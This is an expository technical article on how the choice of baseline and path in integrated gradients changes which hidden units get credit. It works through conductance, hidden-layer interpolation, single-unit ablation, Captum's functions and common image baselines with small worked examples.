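# Baselines and Paths in Integrated Gradients: How They Change Which Hidden Units Get Credit for a Class or Concept

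## What integrated gradients computes, and why it needs a baseline and a path

Integrated gradients explains a neural network's output by dividing a single output number, such as an image classifier's score for the label "zebra," among the parts of the input. Each pixel or word gets a positive or negative share of the credit, called an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. The same calculation can score the numbers inside a network, and people use those scores to say which internal parts carry a class, a concept or a fact.

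A network computes its output in layers. The input is a list of numbers (pixel intensities, say, or the vectors that stand for words), and each layer computes a new list from the one before, usually by taking weighted sums and passing each through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every number in the lists between input and output is a hidden unit, or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, apply one set of weights, a filter, at every position in the picture. People who study them often treat the whole filter as one unit and sum its credit over positions, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) did in *How Important Is a Neuron?*

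### Why a single gradient misleads

The gradient of an output gives, for each input, how fast the output would change if that input alone changed slightly. It does not measure how much each input contributed to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy model of the capital that two investments produce after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the second investment returns far more per dollar. But someone who put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second would get 1,050 dollars from the first and only 100 from the second. To calculate each input's contribution, we have to multiply its slope by an amount, which here is the number of dollars invested.

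In a linear model that is enough, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network the slope varies, and at the actual input it can be close to zero even for a feature that strongly affects the output. This is called saturation. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate it with a two-step network in which the input $x$ becomes $y = 2x$, and $y$ becomes $z = \min(y, 1)$, which rises with $y$ up to 1 and then stays flat. (Their paper prints "max," but its numbers hold only for the minimum.) At $x = 1$, the hidden unit $y$ equals 2 and the output is 1. Small changes in $y$ don't change the output, so the gradient at $y$ and the gradient times the activation are both 0. But the input affects the output only through $y$, and the output would be 0 if $y$ were 0.

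The product of gradient and activation can also be too large. For example, if $z = \max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y = 1.1$, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so $y$ gets a credit of 1.1, which is eleven times the output.

Saturation is common in trained networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the pixel intensities of thirty images from zero up to their true values and recorded the Inception image classifier's score for the top label. For most of the images, the score had leveled off by the time the pixels reached a fifth of their intensity. The raw class score, which the softmax function converts into a probability, also leveled off, as did the activations in the hidden layers. Inception labeled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but the pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking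 out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966.

### The formula and its baseline

Integrated gradients replaces the one gradient at the input with an average of gradients along a line of inputs leading up to it. The line starts at a reference input, the baseline, which for images is often an all-black picture. If $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the baseline, the credit of the $i$-th input number is

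$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. All the input numbers change together, each in proportion to its total change. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to the $i$-th number at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the line. The factor in front is the total change in the $i$-th number, which corresponds to the dollars invested.

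In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 1, the slope of $z$ in $x$ is 2 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1 and the distance is 1, so $x$ gets a credit of 1, the full rise in the output. The hidden unit gets the same credit as it rises from 0 to 2, because its slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second. Dhamdhere and colleagues call a hidden unit's credit, computed this way, its conductance. The method also corrects the example where the credit was too large, since the slope is 0 until $y$ passes 1 and the credit is 0.1.

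Integrated gradients needs a baseline because assigning credit requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause, which the baseline represents. They recommend choosing a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, so that the credits add up to roughly the score being explained.

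*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example of how the baseline changes the credit each input gets. Let $F = x_1 x_2$ and let the input be (1, 1), so that the output is 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), the slope in each variable is $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input. This averages to ½, so the two variables share the credit equally. If the baseline is (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes along the path, and it gets all the credit. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were hidden units, changing only the baseline would turn a tie into a ranking, with $x_2$ at the top and $x_1$ at zero.

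### Paths and completeness

Nothing forces the points between baseline and input to lie on a straight line. A path is any continuous, piecewise smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and each path defines its own way of giving credit, called a path method:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

Here $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which the $i$-th number moves at time $t$. Integrated gradients is the path method whose path is a straight line. Economists had long used these integrals to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. The straight-line version goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1974.

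Every path method satisfies completeness, which means the credits add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The two-line proof applies the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem for line integrals.

$$\frac{d}{dt}F\big(\gamma(t)\big) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)$$

$$\sum_i A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt = F(x) - F(x')$$

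The path has dropped out of the last expression, so the total depends only on the two endpoints, but how that total is divided among the inputs depends on the path. In the earlier example, $F = x_1 x_2$, suppose we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$. While $x_1$ rises, the slope of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 0$, so $x_1$ gets no credit. While $x_2$ rises, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Completeness holds for both paths, so it can't be used to choose between them.

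Completeness also holds inside the network. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) show this for the straight-line path in input space in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. The credits of the units on any complete cut through the network, such as one full layer, add up to the same difference in output.

Most path methods in use follow monotone paths, on which no coordinate reverses direction. Without this restriction, a feature can get credit even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Suppose again that $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), so that only $x_1$ differs. A non-monotone path could lower $x_2$ to 0, raise $x_1$ to 1, and then return $x_2$ to 1. $F$ stays at 0 on the first two legs and rises to 1 on the third, where only $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The credits still sum to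 the change in $F$, as completeness requires. The 2017 paper said without qualification that completeness guarantees credit to a feature if it is the only one that differs and the output changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) corrects this claim because, for path methods, the guarantee holds only when the path is monotone.

The guarantee itself is one of several axioms, or desirable properties, that the 2017 paper sets out alongside completeness:

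- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets nonzero credit, while a feature on which the function does not depend gets none.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently they are built.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
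- **Symmetry:** two features that play interchangeable roles in the function, and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal credit.

The last of these is the main formal argument for the straight line, though later authors dispute the proofs that no other path qualifies.

### The sum that people actually compute

A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice people take $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and average the gradients there:

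$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

With $m = 1$, the only point is the input itself, and the saturated example again gets a credit of 0. Five steps give slopes of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the credit is 0.8, and 25 steps give a credit of 0.96. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5 percent, although a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommended checking that the credits add up to the difference in output, and taking more steps if they do not.

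*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in this check equals the numerical error of the sum. This is only the error in the total, so if one unit gets 0.3 too much credit and another 0.3 too little, the gap is zero but the ranking may still be wrong.

Each step requires a backward pass through the network, and the number of steps varies widely between recent papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 steps to score neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. *XU-RS* (2026), also a language-model study, compares a prompt with 128 baselines, using 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for the other five. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses seven steps. Its appendix shows that the number of steps can change the paper's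 main quantity, a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are, which is 0.10 with three steps, 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven.

Using more steps does not solve every problem with saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, used 200 steps from a zero baseline and split the path where the raw class score had made 90 percent of its rise. In the image classifier Inception-v3, this point was on average 28 percent of the way along the path. The flat stretch after it contributed only a tenth of the summed credit, but its pixel credits were, in overall magnitude, about two and a half times as large as those from the rising stretch.

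Pixels can keep accumulating credit where the output is flat along the line, because a flat output means only that their effects cancel. Individual slopes can still be large, some positive and some negative. When the researchers removed pixels in order of credit, rankings based only on the stretch where the output rises did better than rankings based on the whole line, in all three networks they tried. They tested only pixels, but the same arithmetic applies to the units of a hidden layer.

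This depends partly on the choice of output to explain. The softmax multiplies the gradient of the chosen class's raw score by $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the class probability. For the camera photograph, with $p = 0.9938$, that factor is about 0.006, so the gradients along the flat stretch become very small. The gradient of the raw score is not scaled down this way.

### From inputs to lists of units

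The 2017 paper credited only inputs. Arora and colleagues say this omission led to several competing versions of the method for hidden units. People still use these versions widely. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that in Inception, 5 to 10 of 5,484 filters accounted for the classification of a given image. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) scores neurons in language models by scaling each neuron's value up from zero and adding up the gradients of the log probability of the answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of".

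Findings of this kind are lists of the units that carry a concept such as "zebra" or a fact such as the one about Paris. Changing the baseline or the path can change the list, as the example of multiplying two numbers shows. In a trained network, how much it changes depends on where one interpolates (in the input or somewhere inside the network), from which baseline, and along which path.

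## Where to interpolate: in the input, across a hidden layer, or one unit at a time

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph of a zebra a high "zebra" score and an all-black picture a score near zero, and we want to divide the difference among the units of one hidden layer. Each picture produces its own list of activations in that layer. To apply integrated gradients, we also need intermediate points, which we can get in three ways. We can fade the photograph in from black and compute the hidden activations at each step. We can blend the two lists of activations directly. Or we can change one unit at a time to its value for the black picture, holding the other units at their values for the photograph. These procedures can rank the units differently, even though they use the same two pictures.

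### Changing the input and following the units

Dhamdhere and colleagues change the input. Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the units of the layer and let $G$ be the part of the network above them, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$. By the chain rule, an input number affects the output through every unit in the layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

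If we put this sum into the formula for integrated gradients, the credit of each input number splits into one piece per unit:

$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Both derivatives are taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the input line. The pieces form a table with a row for each input number and a column for each unit. Each row sums to the integrated-gradients credit of its input number, and each column sums to the conductance of its unit. The row totals and the column totals have the same sum, so the conductances of a layer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, as the integrated-gradients credits do.

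Lundstrom and colleagues add up only the rows of a column that belong to one patch of a picture, such as one of two traffic lights. This sum is the credit that runs from that patch through the unit.

Taken literally, the formula requires the derivative of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled badly, and they limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels collapses. Moving it inside the integral gives

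$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the speed at which the $i$-th input value changes as $\alpha$ rises. By the chain rule, the bracket is the speed at which the unit's activation changes. The result is the general path formula, slope times speed, applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. The path is the curve that the layer's activations trace as the photograph fades in.

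This version is much easier to compute. We run the network on $m$ evenly spaced inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ between baseline and input, with $x^{(0)} = x'$, and add up

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}\,\Big(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big) .$$

Each step needs one backward pass for the whole layer and a record of how far each unit has moved since the previous step. This is still slower than using a single gradient. On a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with 14 seconds for multiplying one gradient by each unit's change, though they expected better batching to speed up the method.

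A small network shows what conductance rewards. Let $x$ go from 0 to 1, and let

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \max(2x - 1,\, 0), \qquad z = \max(h_1 + h_2 - 1,\, 0) .$$

Both units go from 0 to 1, and so does the output $z$. The unit $h_2$ stays at 0 until $x = \tfrac12$ and then climbs twice as fast as $h_1$. The output stays at 0 until $x = \tfrac23$, and from there its slope in each unit is 1. Over that final third, $h_1$ rises by ⅓ and $h_2$ by ⅔, so these are their conductances. The output depends on both units in the same way, and both change by the same amount overall, but $h_2$ gets more credit because more of its change happens after the output starts to rise.

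When the input moves along a straight line, the activation of a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer cannot both rise and fall, because its weighted sum changes at a constant rate. Activations in later layers can reverse direction, so the hidden curve that conductance uses may not be monotone, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out.

In that case, a unit can get credit even if its activation ends where it began. Suppose $h_1 = x$ as before, while $h_2$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and falls back to 0 during the second, and the output is $h_1 h_2$. The output is 0 at both ends of the path. The conductance of $h_2$ is ¼ over the first half and −¾ over the second, when $h_1$ is larger, for a total of −½. The conductance of $h_1$ is +½.

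A negative score looks odd here, since raising $h_2$ never lowers the output, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that a monotone path cannot produce a negative score for such a function. But the score correctly describes what happened along this path, because the fall in $h_2$ lowered the output by more than the earlier rise in $h_2$ had increased it.

### Averaging the gradient separately

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, had proposed a simpler score a few months before conductance. It is the gradient at the unit, averaged over a distribution $P$ of inputs:

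$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx .$$

The distribution $P$ determines what the score explains. If $P$ puts all its weight on one picture, the score is the gradient at that picture, but if it covers all cat pictures, the score describes the class. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with a version they call internal influence, which spreads $P$ evenly over the line from baseline to input.

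Internal influence contains no term for how far, or in which direction, a unit's activation changes. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network whose only hidden unit computes $y = -x$ from the input $x$, and whose output is $y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The slope of the output in $y$ is 1 everywhere, so the unit's internal influence is +1. Its conductance is −1, which matches the change in the output. They report that internal influence also gave wrong signs in a real network that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

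Raising $y$ would raise the output, so the +1 may be useful to someone who plans to intervene on $y$. But it can't be $y$'s share of the actual change in output, because $y$ went down.

An obvious repair is to multiply the average gradient by the unit's total change:

$$\big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h(x' + \alpha(x - x'))\big)\,d\alpha .$$

This gives the correct −1 in the example with $y = -x$. In the two-unit network, the output's slope with respect to each unit is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so it averages ⅓. Each unit changes by 1 and so gets a credit of ⅓, which makes the total credit ⅔ even though the output rose by 1.

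The missing third comes from multiplying two averages. Conductance averages the product of slope and speed along the path, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = (\text{average slope}) \times (\text{total change}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{slope}, \text{speed}) .$$

$h_1$ moves at a constant speed, so its covariance is zero and the two rules agree. But $h_2$ moves fastest when the slope is high, and its covariance is ⅓. The repaired rule therefore does not satisfy completeness, and more steps will not fix this.

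Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a product of this form to find circuits, the small subnetworks that produce a language model's behavior on a task. They work with pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet." The parts of the model are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the scores belong to connections between parts. For a connection from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is

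$$(z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v} .$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the word embeddings of the original and the altered prompt, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ for the two prompts, and $L$ is the loss. As in the rule above, we interpolate between the embeddings and multiply the average gradient by the total change in $u$. But the sign is reversed, because the change is measured from the original prompt to the altered one, and the gradient is taken at the input of the receiving part $v$. In these models the input of each part is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so adding up the scores of all connections that leave $u$ gives the change in $u$ times the average gradient at $u$.

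### Blending two lists of activations

We can also treat the hidden layer as if it were the input. We run the network once on the baseline and once on the actual input, record the layer's activations both times, and draw a straight line between the two lists:

$$\big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h(x') + t\,(h(x) - h(x'))\big)\,dt .$$

This is hidden-layer integrated gradients. The formula looks almost the same as the previous one, but it evaluates the gradients at different points. Completeness holds because this is ordinary integrated gradients applied to $G$, which equals $F(x')$ and $F(x)$ at the two ends of the line.

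In the two-unit network, both units stay equal along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output starts to rise when both reach ½, and each unit gets a credit of ½. $h_2$ no longer gets more credit than the other unit, as it did under conductance, because the line doesn't reflect when each unit would change along the input path.

The line's midpoint is (½, ½), which this network never produces, because $h_2$ is still 0 when $h_1$ is ½. In a large network, most of the blended activations are probably also ones that the lower layers never produce, and the gradients there describe how the upper layers would respond to them. Conductance avoids this problem, but it uses half-faded photographs, which are unusual inputs themselves.

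The choice makes no difference when the rest of the network is linear. If $G$ is a weighted sum of the units, every slope is constant, so each unit gets its weight times its change whether we follow the input, blend the activations, multiply averages or move one unit alone. For many classifiers this is true of the last hidden layer, provided we explain the raw class score and not the probability.

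### Moving one unit alone

On a single-unit path, one unit goes from its baseline value to its actual value and all the others stay at their actual values. Only one number moves, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the integral directly:

$$\int_{h_j(x')}^{h_j(x)} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(\dots, s, \dots)\,ds = G\big(h(x)\big) - G\big(h(x)\text{ with } h_j \text{ set to } h_j(x')\big) .$$

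The right-hand side is the effect of ablating the unit, which is how far the output drops when the unit's value is replaced. The two sides are exactly equal, however nonlinear the network is. In the two-unit network, resetting $h_1$ to 0 while $h_2$ stays at 1 takes the output from 1 to 0, so $h_1$ gets a credit of 1, and so does $h_2$ by the same calculation. The credits sum to 2, twice the change in the output.

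One forward pass gives a unit's ablation effect exactly, so there is little reason to approximate it with an integral when testing only a few units. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tests many thousands. It studies how language models make verbs agree with subjects, and its nodes are mostly learned directions in activation space, which the researchers find easier to interpret than single neurons. To measure a node's effect directly, they would run the model on "The teacher," replace the node's value with its value for "The teachers," and record the change in the model's preference between "are" and "is." They estimate this effect by multiplying the change in the node's value by gradients at 10 points between the two values. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating such learned directions, gives the same kind of estimate for a single component while the rest of the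 model runs on the original input.

Marks and colleagues say that the calculation can run in parallel for any number of nodes that do not depend on each other, and that the computation it needs scales with the number of steps times the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues describe the procedure as one set of forward passes per sublayer. With so few passes, however, all the nodes in a sublayer must move together.

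But in that case the path is the straight line across the layer and no longer a single-unit path. The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ do not depend on each other either, yet moving them separately gives each a score of 1, while moving them together gives each ½. The joint scores add up to the effect of patching the whole group at once, and they can be far from the effects of patching its members one by one.

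Studies that look for "knowledge neurons," the units behind a stored fact, often scale one neuron at a time, so they follow single-unit paths.

### What each rule measures

In the two-unit network, neither unit can raise the output alone. If we change the output to $\min(h_1 + h_2,\, 1)$, either unit can bring it to its maximum alone. The units behave as before, and the output still goes from 0 to 1.

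| Rule | $h_1$, both needed | $h_2$, both needed | Sum | $h_1$, either enough | $h_2$, either enough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Straight line across the layer | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Average gradient times total change | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 4⁄3 |
| Single-unit paths | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conductance reverses its ranking when either unit is enough, because the output responds early and then levels off at $x = \tfrac23$, and most of the change in the hidden units up to that point is in $h_1$. A high conductance therefore means that the unit was changing while the output was sensitive to it, as this input faded in from this baseline. This is the right score for finding out how the pixels' credit flows through the layer.

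The straight line across the layer connects two sets of the layer's activations, and integrating along it assigns each unit a share of the difference in output between them. How the lower layers got from one set of activations to the other does not affect these shares.

A single-unit path measures how the output would change if we reset one unit to its baseline and left the others alone. If the output needs both of two units, each gets full credit, but if either is enough, both get zero because the other unit still produces the output. These scores correctly predict the effect of ablating one unit, but someone who took the zeros to mean that both units are irrelevant would throw out everything that produces the output. The scores also depend on where we hold the other units. If we held them at their baseline values instead, both units would score 0 when both are needed and 1 when either is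 enough.

The average gradient times the total change is best read as a linear estimate of a unit's effect, using a slope typical of the path. It takes little compute to apply to a whole model, because one set of interpolated inputs yields the gradients at every layer. Interpolating in a straight line across a hidden layer needs a new set of runs for each layer. Hanna and colleagues report that the two approaches find circuits of about the same quality.

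### Does the layer have a preferred set of axes?

Conductance and the straight line both satisfy completeness, so that property gives no reason to prefer either. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short online post, argues for the straight line on other grounds. A layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe using any set of perpendicular axes. The post argues that hidden layers have no obviously preferred axes, so credit should behave sensibly when we rotate them. If we measure activations from the baseline and rotate the axes until the activation vector lies along the first one, all the other coordinates are zero. Under the post's extra axiom, the first coordinate must then get all the credit and the others none.

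The straight line passes this test, since the other coordinates stay at zero all the way along it. To show that other monotone paths fail, the post constructs a function that falls off away from the line. Let $u$ be the distance traveled in the direction of the activation vector and $v$ the displacement to the side, and let the output be $u\,e^{-|v|^2}$. If the activation vector has length $U$, the output rises from 0 to $U$. Along any path, the credit for $u$ is

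$$\int e^{-|v|^2}\,du .$$

On a monotone path $u$ never decreases, so this equals $U$ only if $v$ is zero throughout, that is, if the path is the straight line. Any other monotone path gives $u$ less than $U$, and by completeness the difference goes to coordinates that are zero at both ends. Averaging over several paths does not help, because no path gives $u$ more than $U$ to make up for the others. For example, suppose the layer goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising the first unit and then the second. The total is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, of which the direction of the activation vector gets 1.21 and the sideways direction gets 0.20.

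How much this proves depends on which axioms one accepts. The post borrows a theorem from the cost-sharing literature that the usual axioms allow only monotone paths and averages of them. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks without a further axiom: if no step toward the input lowers the output, no credit may be negative. Without that axiom, non-monotone paths are not ruled out, and the curve behind conductance can be non-monotone.

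That curve doesn't depend on the choice of axes either, because the input line determines it. Conductance violates the axiom for a different reason. It can credit a direction in which the layer moved and came back. Whether this is a fault depends on whether we want to explain two states of the layer or the path between them. In the two-unit network, the two rules agree if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, because the output depends only on the sum of the units. Both rules then give all the credit to the sum and none to the difference.

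The premise about axes is also doubtful for some layers. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units of a ReLU layer a special set of axes. The premise is more plausible for layers that only add vectors together.

One commenter also saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline and did not think completeness was necessary. The reply was that without completeness, the scores have no normalization and hardly count as attributions. Both positions seem tenable to the extent that they concern different questions, since a list of ablation effects doesn't have to add up the way a division into shares does.

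Integrated gradients is slower than ablation for measuring a single effect. But to measure the effect of each of $d$ features in one layer on each of $d$ features in the next, separate ablations take about $d^2$ forward passes, while integrated gradients takes about $d$ times the number of integration steps.

Someone on the post's side raised the axiom's most awkward consequence in a reply. For a single input, the direction identified as important is always that of the activation vector, whatever the network computes. Learning anything about reusable features therefore requires combining many inputs. Apollo Research does this by taking the root mean square of the credits over a dataset, but the result no longer satisfies completeness.

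### The rules in Captum

Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has function names that are easy to misread. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* separates methods for a model's inputs from "layer" and "neuron" methods. The layer methods, documented in *Layer Attribution*, score hidden units. The neuron methods, documented in *Neuron Attribution*, instead take one unit the user has picked and return a score for every input number.

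| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `LayerConductance` | Conductance of each unit |
| `LayerIntegratedGradients` | Credit along the straight line between two activation vectors |
| `InternalInfluence` | Average gradient along the input line, without the unit's change |
| `LayerFeatureAblation` | Effect of replacing each unit alone, equal to the single-unit path |
| `NeuronIntegratedGradients` | Credit of each input number for the chosen unit's own value |
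| `NeuronConductance` | The chosen unit's conductance, split among the input numbers |

Multiplying the result of `InternalInfluence` by the difference between the layer's activations for the two inputs gives the average gradient times the total change. Shrikumar and colleagues named their formula "Neuron Integrated Gradients," but Captum implements it in `LayerConductance`. The Captum function with that name explains the unit's value and doesn't involve the class score.

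Even there, the results differ slightly because Captum multiplies each change in the unit's value by the gradient at the start of the step, while Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient at the end. With four even steps in the two-unit network, gradients from the start give 0.25 and 0.5, and gradients from the end give 0.5 and 1. Both approach ⅓ and ⅔ as the number of steps grows.

To treat a whole convolutional filter as one unit, we can sum its conductances over positions, but we can't do the same with ablation effects. In the two-unit network, ablating either unit alone has an effect of 1, and ablating both together also has an effect of 1. `LayerFeatureAblation` replaces each position separately unless the user supplies a mask that groups them.

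The functions also have different default baselines. If the user specifies no baseline, `LayerIntegratedGradients` runs an all-zero input through the network and starts from the resulting activations, as Captum's source code shows. `LayerFeatureAblation` sets the unit itself to zero. A unit with a positive bias can be active even for a black image, and for such a unit the two defaults differ in baseline as well as path. To compare only the paths, one has to pass the layer's activations for the baseline input to `LayerFeatureAblation` as its replacement values.

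## Choosing the baseline: zero, uniform, blurred, or averaged over data

Captum's baselines default to zero, but zero can be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a health model that takes blood sugar as an input and has correctly learned that very low readings are dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline were both zero, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ would be zero, and blood sugar would get no credit for the prediction of high risk, even though a reading of zero would be fatal.

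Integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value, so choosing a baseline means choosing what counts as the absence of each feature. For images, people have used black, other constant colors, random noise, blurred copies and other photographs. For text, they use special tokens such as the mask and padding tokens. Each baseline also produces its own hidden-unit activations, and the units get credit for changes from those values.

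Two neighboring pixels are enough to show how the baselines differ. Let their intensities be $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let a hidden layer have three units. One responds to brightness, $B = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, one to darkness, $D = 1 - B$, and one to an edge, $E = \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$. Their activations are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. If the output is the sum of the three, each unit's credit is the change in its activation from the baseline to the image, whichever path we take.

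| Baseline | Brightness unit | Darkness unit | Edge unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| White picture | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Blurred copy, (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Random noise, averaged over many draws | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.23 |
| Training pictures (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), averaged | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| All three activations set to zero | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

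The darkness unit ranks last in credit with a black baseline and first with a white one. The edge unit gets all the credit with a blurred baseline and none with the two training pictures as baselines.

### Black and other constant colors

A black baseline treats black pixels as missing features. Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, an image classifier, and found that the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the label "killer whale." A baseline of any other constant color has the same problem with pixels of that color. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the method's inventors knowingly accepted this because a missing feature should not get credit, but the whale's black skin is part of the animal being classified.

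The same thing happens to hidden units. Suppose a unit responds to dark patches and takes input only from pixels that are black in the photograph. Those pixels don't change as the photograph fades in from black, so the unit's activation stays the same. The unit may be highly active, and the output may depend on it, but conductance gives it zero credit. So do a straight-line path through the layer's activations and a single-unit path that starts from the unit's activation for the black image. Changing the path can't fix this, because the unit's activation is the same at both ends.

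Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for a black and a white baseline. In a linear model, this means that mid-gray pixels get no credit, instead of black or white ones. A pixel with weight $w$ and intensity $x$ gets $wx$ from the black baseline and $w(x - 1)$ from the white one, which average to $w(x - \tfrac12)$, the same result a mid-gray baseline would give. In a nonlinear network, the two results for a mid-gray pixel need not cancel.

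Black and zero are not always the same baseline, because people usually rescale pixel values before training. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) rescales the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset to run from −0.42 to 2.82, so black is −0.42 and an all-zero image is dark gray, 13 percent of the way from black to white.

Tan also repeated an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues that shows how arbitrary the zero point is. Tan added 0.5 to every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate, so the network's predictions stayed the same. The credits changed with a baseline fixed at zero, but not with a black baseline, defined as the darkest value in the picture, because that value shifts with the data. Shifting the zero baseline by 0.5 also restored the original credits.

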